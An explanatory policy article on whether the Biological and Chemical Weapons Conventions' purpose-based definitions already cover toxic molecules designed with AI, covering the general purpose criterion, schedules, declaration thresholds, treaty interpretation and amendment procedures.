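# Whether purpose-based arms control treaties can cover new AI capabilities without amendment

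## Weapons treaties, AI laws and what it means to cover a new capability

Nearly every state has renounced biological and chemical weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened in 1993. Both treaties ban biological agents, toxins or toxic chemicals according to what the holder intends to do with them, not from a closed list of substances. States therefore hold that the bans extend to science unknown when the treaties were written. Artificial intelligence is the latest test of that position. AI systems can now help chemists design molecules and plan how to make them, and governments must decide whether the treaties already cover such work or need to be amended. In several places, lawmakers who regulate AI directly have instead attached duties to a model once its training computation passes a set amount.

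### A molecule that appears on no list

Suppose an AI system built for drug discovery proposes a molecule that would be highly toxic to people. No chemist has made it before, and no treaty or government lists it as a controlled chemical. Somebody then makes it. Is that already illegal, and would the authorities find out?

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that AI is already speeding up the search for new compounds, the prediction of their toxicity and the planning of routes to make them. The report comes from a working group that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The group saw some benefit for the OPCW, because the same tools could help its staff anticipate threats that fall outside the schedules, the treaty's three lists of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. It also warned that misuse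 of the tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design a toxic chemical.

A state that has joined the Convention is already barred from making the molecule as a weapon. Under a rule known as the general purpose criterion, the treaty treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose such as medicine, research or protection. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended for weapons purposes counts as a chemical weapon whether or not the schedules name it. The rule still applies if software came up with the structure, because the definitions article in the OPCW's published text covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". The treaty does allow a pharmaceutical company to make a gram of the same molecule to study an antidote.

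The molecule would probably go unreported. It is not on the schedules, which set out what states and companies must report, and unscheduled chemicals are reported only when they are made at industrial scale. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty's inspection rules, gives two thresholds for unlisted organic chemicals. A plant site goes on the list that its government sends to the OPCW if it made more than 200 tonnes of them in the previous year, or if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. A laboratory that makes a few grams, or even a few hundred kilograms, is far below both thresholds, yet the OPCW notes that milligrams of the most potent nerve agents can kill. The tonnage rules were never meant to catch small batches. The UK government (2016) explains in its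 guidance on inspections that these plants matter because their production capabilities are versatile. The concern is that a large factory could switch to making something else.

The OPCW has already heard a similar case that did not involve AI. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, in October 2026, Britain said it was "highly likely" that Russia had used epibatidine, a lethal toxin, to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but Britain counted the poisoning among Russia's violations of the Convention and saw no need to add epibatidine to the schedules first. In the same statement, it backed a plan for a network of laboratories that could analyse such toxins, so that the OPCW could help identify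 them quickly wherever they were used. Whether or not the accusation is right, Britain read the Convention as banning this use of epibatidine well before the laboratory network was in place.

### The two conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention legally binds 189 states, called states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. Another four states are signatories, which have signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, the step that would bind them. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, counts 190 states parties. The treaty, which has only 15 articles, entered into force in March 1975 and was the first multilateral agreement to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. States parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire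 or retain biological weapons, and never to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to make or acquire them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. States have tried since 1991 to negotiate a verification protocol. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, an overview by an American non-profit, gives one reason why this is hard, which is that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. Instead of inspections, states send each other reports on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Many states do not submit these reports, and 48 did so for 2016. Talks on stronger measures continue. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group with verification on its agenda ended its August 2026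 session with five negotiating days left to finish its report.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges states to destroy any they have. It has 193 states parties, a figure repeated in TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (November 2026), and four states remain outside. *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (Clapham and Hotchkiss, 2025) compares it with the Biological Weapons Convention, which runs to fewer than four pages and has no implementing body. The chemical treaty runs to 167 pages and has a permanent body that verifies compliance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In July 2023, after 26 years, the OPCW confirmed that the last of the stockpiles declared by states had been destroyed, more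 than 72,000 tonnes of agent in total. Clapham and Hotchkiss, who both work for the OPCW, are justifiably proud of that figure, but it covers only what states declared, and the maker of the molecule in the example would not declare it.

Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, fall under both treaties.

Under each convention, states parties meet about every five years at a review conference to assess how the treaty is working. The next is due in 2027 for the biological convention and in 2028 for the chemical one. An amendment is a much more demanding step, a formal change to the treaty's text through the procedure the treaty lays down. An amendment to the biological convention needs acceptance by a majority of states parties, and even then it binds only those that accept it. States have often preferred to settle questions of meaning at a review conference. For instance, the article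 that sets out the biological ban does not mention using biological weapons, but the 1996 review conference affirmed, without amending the text, that use is a violation.

### Three ways to define what a rule covers

The general purpose criterion is an example of a purpose-based definition, which classifies a thing by what it is for, whatever technology produced it. Such a rule covers new science even if nobody has noticed that it is new. However, somebody has to establish the purpose. A flask of the example molecule looks the same in a weapons programme and in an antidote laboratory, so whoever applies the rule has to determine its purpose from the people who work there, the quantity and the paperwork.

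A technology-based definition names a device, component or technique. For example, the Mine Ban Treaty, in force since 1999, bans antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Lebanon became the 162nd country to join, in May 2026, a few months after five European states left, citing their security. The treaty has no exemption for a government that wants mines only to defend its own border, so there is no need to argue about intent. The weakness of such a definition is that it misses devices that have similar effects but aren't named. Human Rights Watch remarks that the unexploded cluster munitions in Lebanon's fields "effectively act as landmines", but they are a different device, so the states that wanted them banned had to negotiate a separate treaty in 2008.

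A rule can also use a numerical threshold, such as the 200-tonne line for chemical plants, which is easy to apply because a company knows its output and an inspector can check the books. Some AI laws similarly set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. The models behind the well-known chatbots are general-purpose AI models, meaning that they can perform many different tasks and have no single intended use. Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The totals are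 so large that laws write them as powers of ten.

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is at best a rough guide to what the model can do, and it does not indicate what a given user wants from it. A small, specialised program for designing molecules could fall far below a threshold meant for chatbots and still produce the molecule in the example. A purpose test, by contrast, is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the model has no single purpose.

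A single treaty can use all of these methods for different jobs. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans by purpose, lists particular chemicals in its schedules so that states know what to declare, and sets tonnage thresholds above which factories making unlisted chemicals must be declared. Much confusion about AI and chemical weapons comes from mistaking one of these parts for the whole treaty.

### Four senses of "covered"

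*Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, a commentary in Modern Diplomacy, warns that AI could enable new lethal chemicals "beyond the scope of the CWC". This is wrong about the ban, for the reasons above, but nearly right about routine reporting. The word "covered" can cause the same confusion, so it needs to be separated into four meanings.

An act is *prohibited* when the treaty forbids it. Making the unlisted molecule as a weapon is covered in this sense, and so is making a novel pathogen as a weapon under the biological convention. Extending a prohibition to new science takes no extra work, and states can truthfully say that an act is prohibited without knowing what is happening in any particular laboratory.

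An act is *monitored* when someone has to declare it or inspectors may routinely check it. The example molecule is not monitored unless a plant makes it by the tonne or a state holds it as a weapon. Every state must send declarations to the OPCW within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, according to *Information About the Convention*, an Indian government page by the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. Those declarations must include any chemical weapons the state holds, listed or not. A government with a secret stock of the molecule would therefore be required to report it, but will not do so. The biological convention has no inspections, whether or not an agent is listed.

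*Regulated nationally* means that a state has to control the act through its own law. Treaties bind states, so a graduate student or start-up that makes the molecule has not broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, but has broken national law if their country has passed one. Both conventions require states to pass such laws. The biological convention obliges each state party to take any measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its control. AI laws also belong under this heading, although they apply earlier, placing duties on a model's developer before anyone has used the model.

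Last, a ban is *enforceable in practice* when someone can detect a violation and do something about it. The chemical convention has a strong tool for this on paper, the challenge inspection. Under the treaty text hosted by FAS, one state party can request an inspection of any facility or location under another's control, declared or not, so inspectors could reach the laboratory with the unlisted molecule if someone suspected it. States must still respond once a violation is detected. In November 2026 Britain told the treaty's members that a Ukrainian investigation had found Russian forces using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the Convention forbids. According to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the OPCW's staff had confirmed that the investigation's methodology met their standards, and Britain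 was still asking for the next step, for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible.

The biological convention gives a state that suspects a breach less recourse. The state can consult the other side or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such an investigation.

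## How a ban based on purpose is worded and applied

### From projectiles to purposes

In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC treaty database), an early treaty against gas warfare, the powers that met at The Hague in 1899 promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The words "sole object" already refer to purpose, but they apply only to projectiles. The Declaration arguably did not cover a shell that scattered both gas and steel fragments, since that shell had two purposes, and it did not cover gas released without a projectile.

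On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied lines. They released around 160 tonnes, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS). The 1899 Hague Declaration on asphyxiating gases covered only projectiles, so an army could avoid its terms by releasing gas another way. That did not make the attack lawful, because the Hague Regulations of 1899 also contained a general ban on poison. A note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* describes the Declaration as applying that older rule to "a particular instrument of warfare".

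The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped the reference to projectiles. Its preamble condemns the wartime use of poison gas of any kind and of "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". That wording covers gas released from cylinders or as a spray, as well as gases that chemists had not yet discovered. The Trench, a research site run by the disarmament specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, reproduces the preamble in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) and recounts that Poland persuaded the other delegates late in the talks to add bacteriological weapons.

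The Protocol deals only with use in war, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, notes that in effect it banned only first use. A ban on use can be fairly loose about definitions, because once an army has released phosgene over a trench, the purpose of the phosgene is clear. A ban on possession is much harder to write. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were all weapons of the First World War, but they are also ingredients in ordinary commercial products, and no government was going to outlaw chlorine.

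Experts in the League of Nations' technical committees worked on this problem for several years and arrived at the general purpose criterion. According to The Trench, the criterion first appeared in full in the draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934. The conference failed, but drafters used the criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and again in the chemical treaty twenty years later. By then they had expanded it into a whole article on definitions, which already appears in the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992).

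### The biological ban, clause by clause

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention is a single sentence. It commits states never to make or keep certain agents and toxins, or certain equipment for using them.

The agents are "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". The word "other" means an agent need not be a microbe. The phrase about origin means a toxin counts whether it comes from a plant or a laboratory.

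The general purpose criterion then applies the ban to any of these "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as prophylactic ones (preventing disease, as a vaccine does) and protective ones (including work on masks and detectors). Type and quantity both matter. A laboratory testing an anthrax vaccine can justify keeping a few vials of the bacterium. It would struggle to justify hundreds of litres, and it could not justify a strain altered solely to make it spread better as a weapon.

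Read literally, the clause sets a test of whether a peaceful programme could justify what a state holds, without using the word "intended". In most cases this amounts to looking for intent, but an accuser can start with the stockpile, which is easier to observe than a plan.

A separate clause bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". A bomb made to disperse bacteria is therefore illegal even when empty.

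The Convention does not explain these terms further. Bertha (2023), in *Interconnectivity of CBW Regimes in Light of Advances of Science and Technology*, argues that this vagueness keeps the ban from going out of date. The drawback, Bertha adds, is that states parties have never agreed on lists of agents or amounts, so the line between permitted and prohibited work is less clear than it is for chemicals.

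### The chemical ban, clause by clause

The Chemical Weapons Convention states the same idea at much greater length. Paragraph 1 of Article II defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices, and equipment for using those munitions, "together or separately". Because of the words "or separately", a state cannot escape the ban by storing the chemical in one depot and the empty shells in another. As the OPCW explains, each component is a chemical weapon in its own right.

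Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by "chemical action on life processes". Many industrial chemicals meet this definition. It excludes explosives, which kill by blast and fragments. It also leaves out harm to plants, so a herbicide becomes a chemical weapon under this article only when someone uses or intends it to harm people or animals. Bertha also reports a concern that nanotechnology could produce materials that act like chemical agents but fall outside both conventions.

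A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, by whatever method.

Paragraph 1 then exempts toxic chemicals and precursors that the holder intends for "purposes not prohibited under this Convention", but only if their "types and quantities" fit those purposes. The holder must meet both conditions, so a chemical held for a lawful purpose is still not exempt if the quantity is far more than that purpose requires.

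The double negative in "not prohibited" is deliberate. The treaty lists the acceptable purposes instead of defining a weapons purpose, and it prohibits all the rest. Prohibition is therefore the default, as The Trench puts it. A new reason to poison people would be prohibited because it is not on the list.

The list is in paragraph 9, and it has four entries:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
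- protective purposes, meaning those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, which leaves armies free to use a rocket fuel that happens to be poisonous;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The biological convention mentions neither military purposes nor law enforcement.

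A munition or device is a chemical weapon if its makers "specifically designed" it to cause death or other harm by releasing toxic chemicals. Other equipment counts if its makers specifically designed it for use directly in connection with such munitions or devices. This design test is narrower than the rule for chemicals. If someone fills an ordinary crop sprayer with nerve agent, the nerve agent is a chemical weapon but the sprayer probably is not, because it was designed to spray crops. Software that proposes a toxic molecule is even further from the definition, because it is neither a chemical nor, on an ordinary reading, equipment of this kind.

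### The test in order

Put together, the clauses give a test that a lawyer or an inspector could work through in four steps.

1. *Substance.* Decide whether the material is a biological agent, a toxin, a toxic chemical or a precursor. If it is none of these, the ban on substances does not apply, although other law may.
2. *Purpose.* Establish what the holder means to do with it, and whether the treaty permits that.
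3. *Type and quantity.* Compare the material with the stated purpose. Is this the sort of substance that such work needs, and is the amount plausible?
4. *Equipment.* Look separately at any munitions, devices or delivery equipment, and decide whether somebody designed them for weapons use.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical is a weapon if it is intended for a prohibited purpose, or if its type and quantity do not fit a permitted one. This applies even if no munition is involved. The Biological Weapons Convention combines purpose and quantity into one judgement about whether holding the agent is justified.

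### Chlorine, which is on no list

Chlorine is a toxic chemical because it attacks the lungs. A waterworks that uses it to disinfect drinking water has a peaceful purpose, and a stock of cylinders in proportion to the water it treats is consistent with that purpose. The cylinders are standard industrial containers. The purpose, quantity and containers are therefore all acceptable, so the chlorine is not a chemical weapon.

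Suppose that an armed group seizes one of those cylinders and plans to drop it on a town. The chemical and the quantity are the same, but the purpose has changed, and the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon at that moment. Whether the cylinder also becomes one depends on what the group does to it. An unmodified cylinder was not built to hurt anyone, but one rebuilt to burst on impact is arguably a device "specifically designed" for harm. Either way, the chlorine alone is enough for a violation.

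The Trench addressed the same question in April 2018, when the OPCW was investigating an attack on the Syrian town of Douma. It concluded that chlorine is a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to harm or kill. Some people had doubted this because chlorine is not listed in the schedules. The Trench gives two reasons for its absence. First, the negotiators of the late 1980s and early 1990s did not believe that anyone would choose it as a weapon again. Second, the world makes, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, which is too much for any inspection system to follow.

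The tonnage rule for unlisted chemicals does not cover chlorine either, because it applies to organic compounds and chlorine is an element. A factory therefore does not have to declare its chlorine to the OPCW, however much it makes. Each government must still take "necessary measures" at home. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists possible examples, including export controls, codes of practice and policies to stop people diverting vulnerable chemicals. The Convention prohibits a chlorine attack, and governments can regulate chlorine nationally, but the OPCW does not routinely monitor it.

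### Thiodiglycol, which is on one

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in pen ink. PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* notes that it is also a precursor of sulfur mustard, the blister agent known as mustard gas. Unlike chlorine, it is in the schedules. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition of the schedules, lists it in part B of Schedule 2.

An ink manufacturer can lawfully buy 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a precursor, because its purpose is peaceful, as long as it sells enough ink to make that quantity plausible. Its mixing tanks are ordinary industrial equipment. The treaty, as published by FAS, still requires a declaration for any plant site that produced, processed or consumed more than one tonne of the chemical in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next. Above ten tonnes, the site is also open to routine inspection.

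By contrast, a militia with 900 kilograms intended for mustard gas is below the declaration threshold, but every kilogram is a chemical weapon. The thresholds govern declarations and inspections, and staying below them does not make a banned purpose legal.

The table gives the thresholds in tonnes. The Schedule 2 figures are the same in the treaty and in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), which also gives the Schedule 3 figures.

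| Where the chemical appears | Example | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 0.001 tonnes | 0.01 tonnes |
| Schedule 2, part A, all others | PFIB, a toxic industrial gas | 0.1 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
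| No schedule, and not organic | Chlorine | None | None |

The thresholds apply to producing, processing or consuming Schedule 2 chemicals, but only to producing Schedule 3 chemicals. Schedule 1 has a separate, much stricter regime, under which states may produce the chemicals only in small volumes and under OPCW supervision.

A company's declaration must state what the chemical is for. The British form, for example, has boxes for use on site, sale within the country and direct export, with codes for the type of product. It is an offence to fail to return the form without a reasonable excuse, or to knowingly give false information. A British company that handles less than the threshold still reports basic quantities, which the government adds to a national total.

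Inspectors then check the declaration against the plant. The OPCW must give the government at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit can last up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals, compare production and consumption with the declared figures, and check records for signs that the chemical has been diverted to a prohibited use. They also take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. At the ink factory, much of this is bookkeeping. If 50 tonnes went in and the ink accounts for only 40, the company has to explain where the other 10 went.

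### What the schedules do

The Annex on Chemicals states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The schedules therefore do not determine whether chlorine or thiodiglycol counts as a chemical weapon.

The criteria for listing a chemical fit that job because they consider both how dangerous it is and how much industry needs it. Schedule 1 is for chemicals, such as sarin, that states have used or developed as weapons, or that pose a similarly high risk, and that have little or no other use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities for lawful purposes. Schedule 3 is the most lightly controlled list and allows for large-scale commerce. Phosgene is on it for that reason, despite its notorious use as a weapon in the First World War, so a chemical's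 schedule is a poor guide to how deadly it is.

Some entries in the schedules describe a whole family of molecules by a general formula, so a compound that no chemist has made can already be scheduled if its structure fits. But the families come from the weapons programmes of the last century. Bertha observes that the drafters worked from Cold War ideas of what made a useful weapon, and a new kind of toxic molecule would most likely match none of these families. States can update the lists by technical change, a simpler procedure than amendment.

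In 2018, The Trench found that Russia tends to stress the schedules over the general purpose criterion, including in its positions on chlorine. A government under suspicion might prefer a list because it is easier to deny having a named substance than to defend a purpose. But the Annex's own disclaimer leaves very little support for putting the schedules first.

### Where the test is hard to apply

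Establishing the purpose is still the greatest practical difficulty. Inspectors have to judge it from people, quantities and paperwork, all of which can mislead. A government could also hold a lawful stock of a precursor for years and then decide to turn it into a weapon, and nothing in the warehouse would look different on the day it decided. The "types and quantities" condition helps because it ties the claimed purpose to something inspectors can check. It helps less with very potent substances, because an amount that suits a research laboratory may also be enough to kill. Bertha concludes that the criterion's success depends in practice on how well states implement it. This seems right, particularly for biology, where there are no inspectors.

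#### Defensive research

Both conventions permit protective work, which raises a version of this problem that better record-keeping would not solve. Scientists may need a dangerous agent to test a vaccine, mask or antidote against it, and they may want to find out whether a new weapon is possible so that they can prepare for an enemy's use of it. Up to a point, these experiments are the same as those in a weapons programme. A rival government that sees only the experiments may well assume that they are meant to produce a weapon and start its own defensive work, which will look just as suspicious to the first government.

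The chemical convention eases the problem by limiting how much of a Schedule 1 agent a state may make, even for protection, but the biological convention has no such limits. The University of Bradford's *Development of the BTWC* (2024), teaching materials on the biological convention, describes British drafts of the treaty from 1969 and 1970 that would have barred "research aimed at production of the kind prohibited". Article I as adopted bans development but does not mention research or indicate where research ends and development begins.

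Nicholas Sims, a scholar of the treaty whose argument the lecture summarises, proposed returning to the British wording. He accepted that it would still be unclear when a line of research had gone too far, but scientists would now bear the burden of proving that their work was legitimate. That burden would also fall on honest researchers, who far outnumber the rest. In 1991, states parties settled a narrower point, agreeing that releasing pathogens or toxins into the open air in experiments with no peaceful justification is inconsistent with Article I.

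#### Law enforcement

Law enforcement is the permitted purpose with the least certain limits. The rules are clearer for riot control agents, such as tear gas, which the Convention defines as unscheduled chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects that wear off soon after exposure. Police may use them, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare, so the legality of using the same canister depends on the purpose. In *Preventing chemical weapons as sciences converge*, written for the November 2018 review conference, Crowley, Shang and Dando report that the OPCW's scientific advisers examined 60 chemicals as possible riot control agents and found that only 17 fitted the definition.

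The words "law enforcement including domestic riot control" imply that law enforcement covers more than riot control, but the treaty does not specify how much more. Some governments have researched incapacitating agents, which include anaesthetics and other drugs that act on the brain. In October 2002, Russian security forces ended the siege of a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of two anaesthetics. By Crowley and colleagues' count, it killed 125 of the 900 hostages. Freeing hostages is law enforcement, and so a permitted purpose, by almost any definition. The stronger objection to the aerosol concerns its type and quantity, because it is hard to call a drug that kills about one in seven hostages consistent with rescuing them.

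The larger fear is that a state could stockpile weapons for military use and call them police equipment. In October 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW said unnamed states might be "cloaking their efforts as legitimate activities such as law enforcement". Crowley and colleagues wanted states parties either to rule that the Convention prohibits incapacitating weapons for law enforcement or to restrict them severely. In 2021 states parties adopted a decision on spraying incapacitating drugs.

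Delivery systems are better evidence of purpose than the chemicals are. If a police force orders tear gas in mortar shells, for example, that is strong evidence that it plans to use the gas for something other than law enforcement. Companies now market large sprayers, multi-barrel launchers and drones that can spread riot control agents over much wider areas than a hand-held grenade can. Crowley and colleagues propose that states agree on which delivery systems are inconsistent with law enforcement, starting with artillery shells, aerial bombs, mortar shells and cluster munitions.

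## Interpretation, technical change and amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement but doesn't define the term, so states have had to work out what it allows. States can adapt a treaty to new developments in five ways. The simplest is evolving interpretation, which applies the treaty's general terms to new facts and requires no meeting. States can also agree on what a provision means, change a technical annex, amend the treaty, or negotiate a new protocol. The more formal methods require more votes and ratifications, but they can create duties that the original text does not contain. A government can rely on interpretation to treat a toxin designed by AI as a chemical weapon, but it would almost certainly need an amendment or a protocol to require every state to make AI developers file declarations with the OPCW.

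### Old words and new facts

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the general rules for interpreting treaties. Courts apply these rules as customary international law, so they also govern older treaties and states that never joined the Convention. Under Article 31, interpreters give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The article does not specify whether this is the ordinary meaning when the treaty was signed or the ordinary meaning today.

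The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, faced this question in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009). An 1858 treaty had given Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of Nicaragua's San Juan river "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that the phrase meant carrying goods to trade, and that commerce in 1858 did not include passenger services. The Court read the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" and ruled that Costa Rican boats could carry paying passengers, including tourists. It reasoned that if a treaty is meant to last indefinitely and uses a generic term whose meaning the parties knew was likely to change, a court should presume that they intended the term to evolve.

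Both weapons conventions are of unlimited duration, and "biological agents" and "toxic chemicals" are very generic terms. But covering a new nerve agent hardly requires this doctrine, because the substance fits the meaning "toxic chemical" has had since 1993. The doctrine matters more when someone wants to extend a word to a different kind of thing, for example by reading "equipment" to include software. Even then, an evolving meaning might not be enough, because the chemical convention narrowly defines the equipment it bans.

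The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, took a cautious approach in its 2018 conclusions on how later agreements and practice affect a treaty's meaning. The General Assembly welcomed the conclusions. Under Conclusion 8, what the parties agree and do after making a treaty can help show whether they meant a term's meaning to evolve. On this view, a government that claims a term's meaning has changed needs support from the text or from the other parties' conduct.

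### Agreeing on a meaning

Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to take account of two kinds of later evidence. Paragraph (a) covers any subsequent agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it. Paragraph (b) covers subsequent practice, meaning conduct in applying the treaty that establishes that the parties agree on its meaning.

Such an agreement is easy to make if all the parties share the same interpretation. The International Law Commission already accepted in its provisional text of 2014 that the agreement need not take any particular form or be binding in itself. Conclusion 10 of the 2018 version requires a common understanding that the parties know about and accept. Silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances called for a reaction.

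Conclusion 11 applies this to conferences of states parties, such as the review conferences of the biological convention. The legal effect of a conference decision depends mainly on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure. The decision counts as a subsequent agreement to the extent that it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties", whatever procedure they used. A paragraph in a final document can therefore settle what a provision means. Adoption by consensus doesn't guarantee this, because a delegation may choose not to block a text even if it doesn't share the underlying interpretation.

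The OPCW's annual Conference of the States Parties is legally different because it is an organ of an international organisation. Under Conclusion 12, which covers such organs, the parties can express an agreement through the organisation's practice. That practice can also contribute to interpretation in its own right, but with less weight than an agreement among all the parties.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a case Australia brought against Japan, the International Court of Justice considered what happens when most parties to a treaty agree and a few object. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, the treaty's governing body, that discouraged lethal research. The Court held that many of these had passed without the support of all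 the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they were not a subsequent agreement or practice under Article 31(3). It accepted that recommendations the Commission adopted by consensus or unanimously could be relevant.

Japan still lost, by twelve votes to four. The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated research aims, not what Japanese officials intended, and found that Japan had not justified the scale of the killing. An inspector applying the general purpose criterion could use much the same test to judge whether a stock of toxin is reasonable for the vaccine research that supposedly requires it.

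### Where interpretation ends

Interpretation identifies the parties' existing rights and duties, while modification changes them, though the line can be hard to see in practice. Under Conclusion 7 of the Commission's text, parties who reach an agreement about a treaty are presumed to intend to interpret it rather than change it. The same conclusion notes that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty by practice alone. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, the Court went somewhat further, accepting that practice can depart from the parties' original intent if it reflects their tacit agreement.

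A workable test is whether the treaty's words can support the proposed reading. "Toxins whatever their origin or method of production" can plainly be read to include toxins made by synthetic biology. No phrase in either convention can be read as a duty to report the training of an AI model, so states that wanted such a duty would have to write it.

Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention govern amendment. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. A legal commentary, *Article 39 General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, describes this rule as residual, since states can agree on their own procedure. Article 40 sets a default procedure for treaties with many parties. Every party must receive the proposal and may take part in deciding on it, but the amendment binds only the states that join it.

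Article 41 lets a smaller group of parties modify the treaty among themselves if the treaty provides for this. They may also do so if the treaty does not forbid the change, the other parties' rights and obligations stay intact, and the change does not depart from a provision in a way that defeats the treaty's purpose. A group of states could probably use this route to exchange reports on AI chemistry tools, but they could not use it to permit each other a new class of toxic weapon.

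### Two amendment procedures and a shortcut

Each convention has its own amendment procedure, so the default rules matter less. Under Article XI of the Biological Weapons Convention, any state party may propose an amendment, which takes effect for the states that accept it once a majority of all parties (95 of 189) have done so. Each remaining state is bound only from the day it accepts, and some might never accept. A successful amendment could therefore leave two versions of the treaty in force for years.

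Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this split by making amendment much harder. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, circulates a proposal, and a third of the states parties must support considering it further within 30 days. An Amendment Conference then votes on the amendment, which needs a majority of all states parties, currently 97 of 193, and fails if any state votes against it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify or accept the amendment. Thirty days after the last of them does so, it binds all states parties, including those that abstained or did not attend.

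The amendment process would be far too slow to keep a list of chemicals current, so the same article provides a separate procedure for technical changes. This procedure covers all changes to the schedules and, with a few exceptions, changes to annex provisions on administrative or technical matters. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing body, then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption and no state party objects within the next 90 days, the change is approved. If a state party objects, the Conference decides on the proposal as a matter of substance. Quinn (2021, *OPCW*) explains in a summary of that year's Conference that, without consensus, such decisions require two-thirds of the members present and voting.

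| | Biological convention: amendment | Chemical convention: amendment | Chemical convention: technical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can alter | Any provision | Any provision | Administrative or technical parts of the annexes, including the schedules |
| Support needed to proceed | None specified | One third of states parties | A recommendation from the Executive Council |
| Effect of one objection | None on the others | Defeats the amendment, if cast as a vote | Sends the proposal to the Conference |
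| Ratification or acceptance | By a majority of states parties | By every state that voted in favour | None |
| Who is bound | Only states that accept | All states parties | All states parties |

The biological convention has no shortcut of this kind because it has no annex. Its ban therefore does not depend on a list that could go out of date, but states also cannot quickly place a new agent under routine monitoring by adding it to one.

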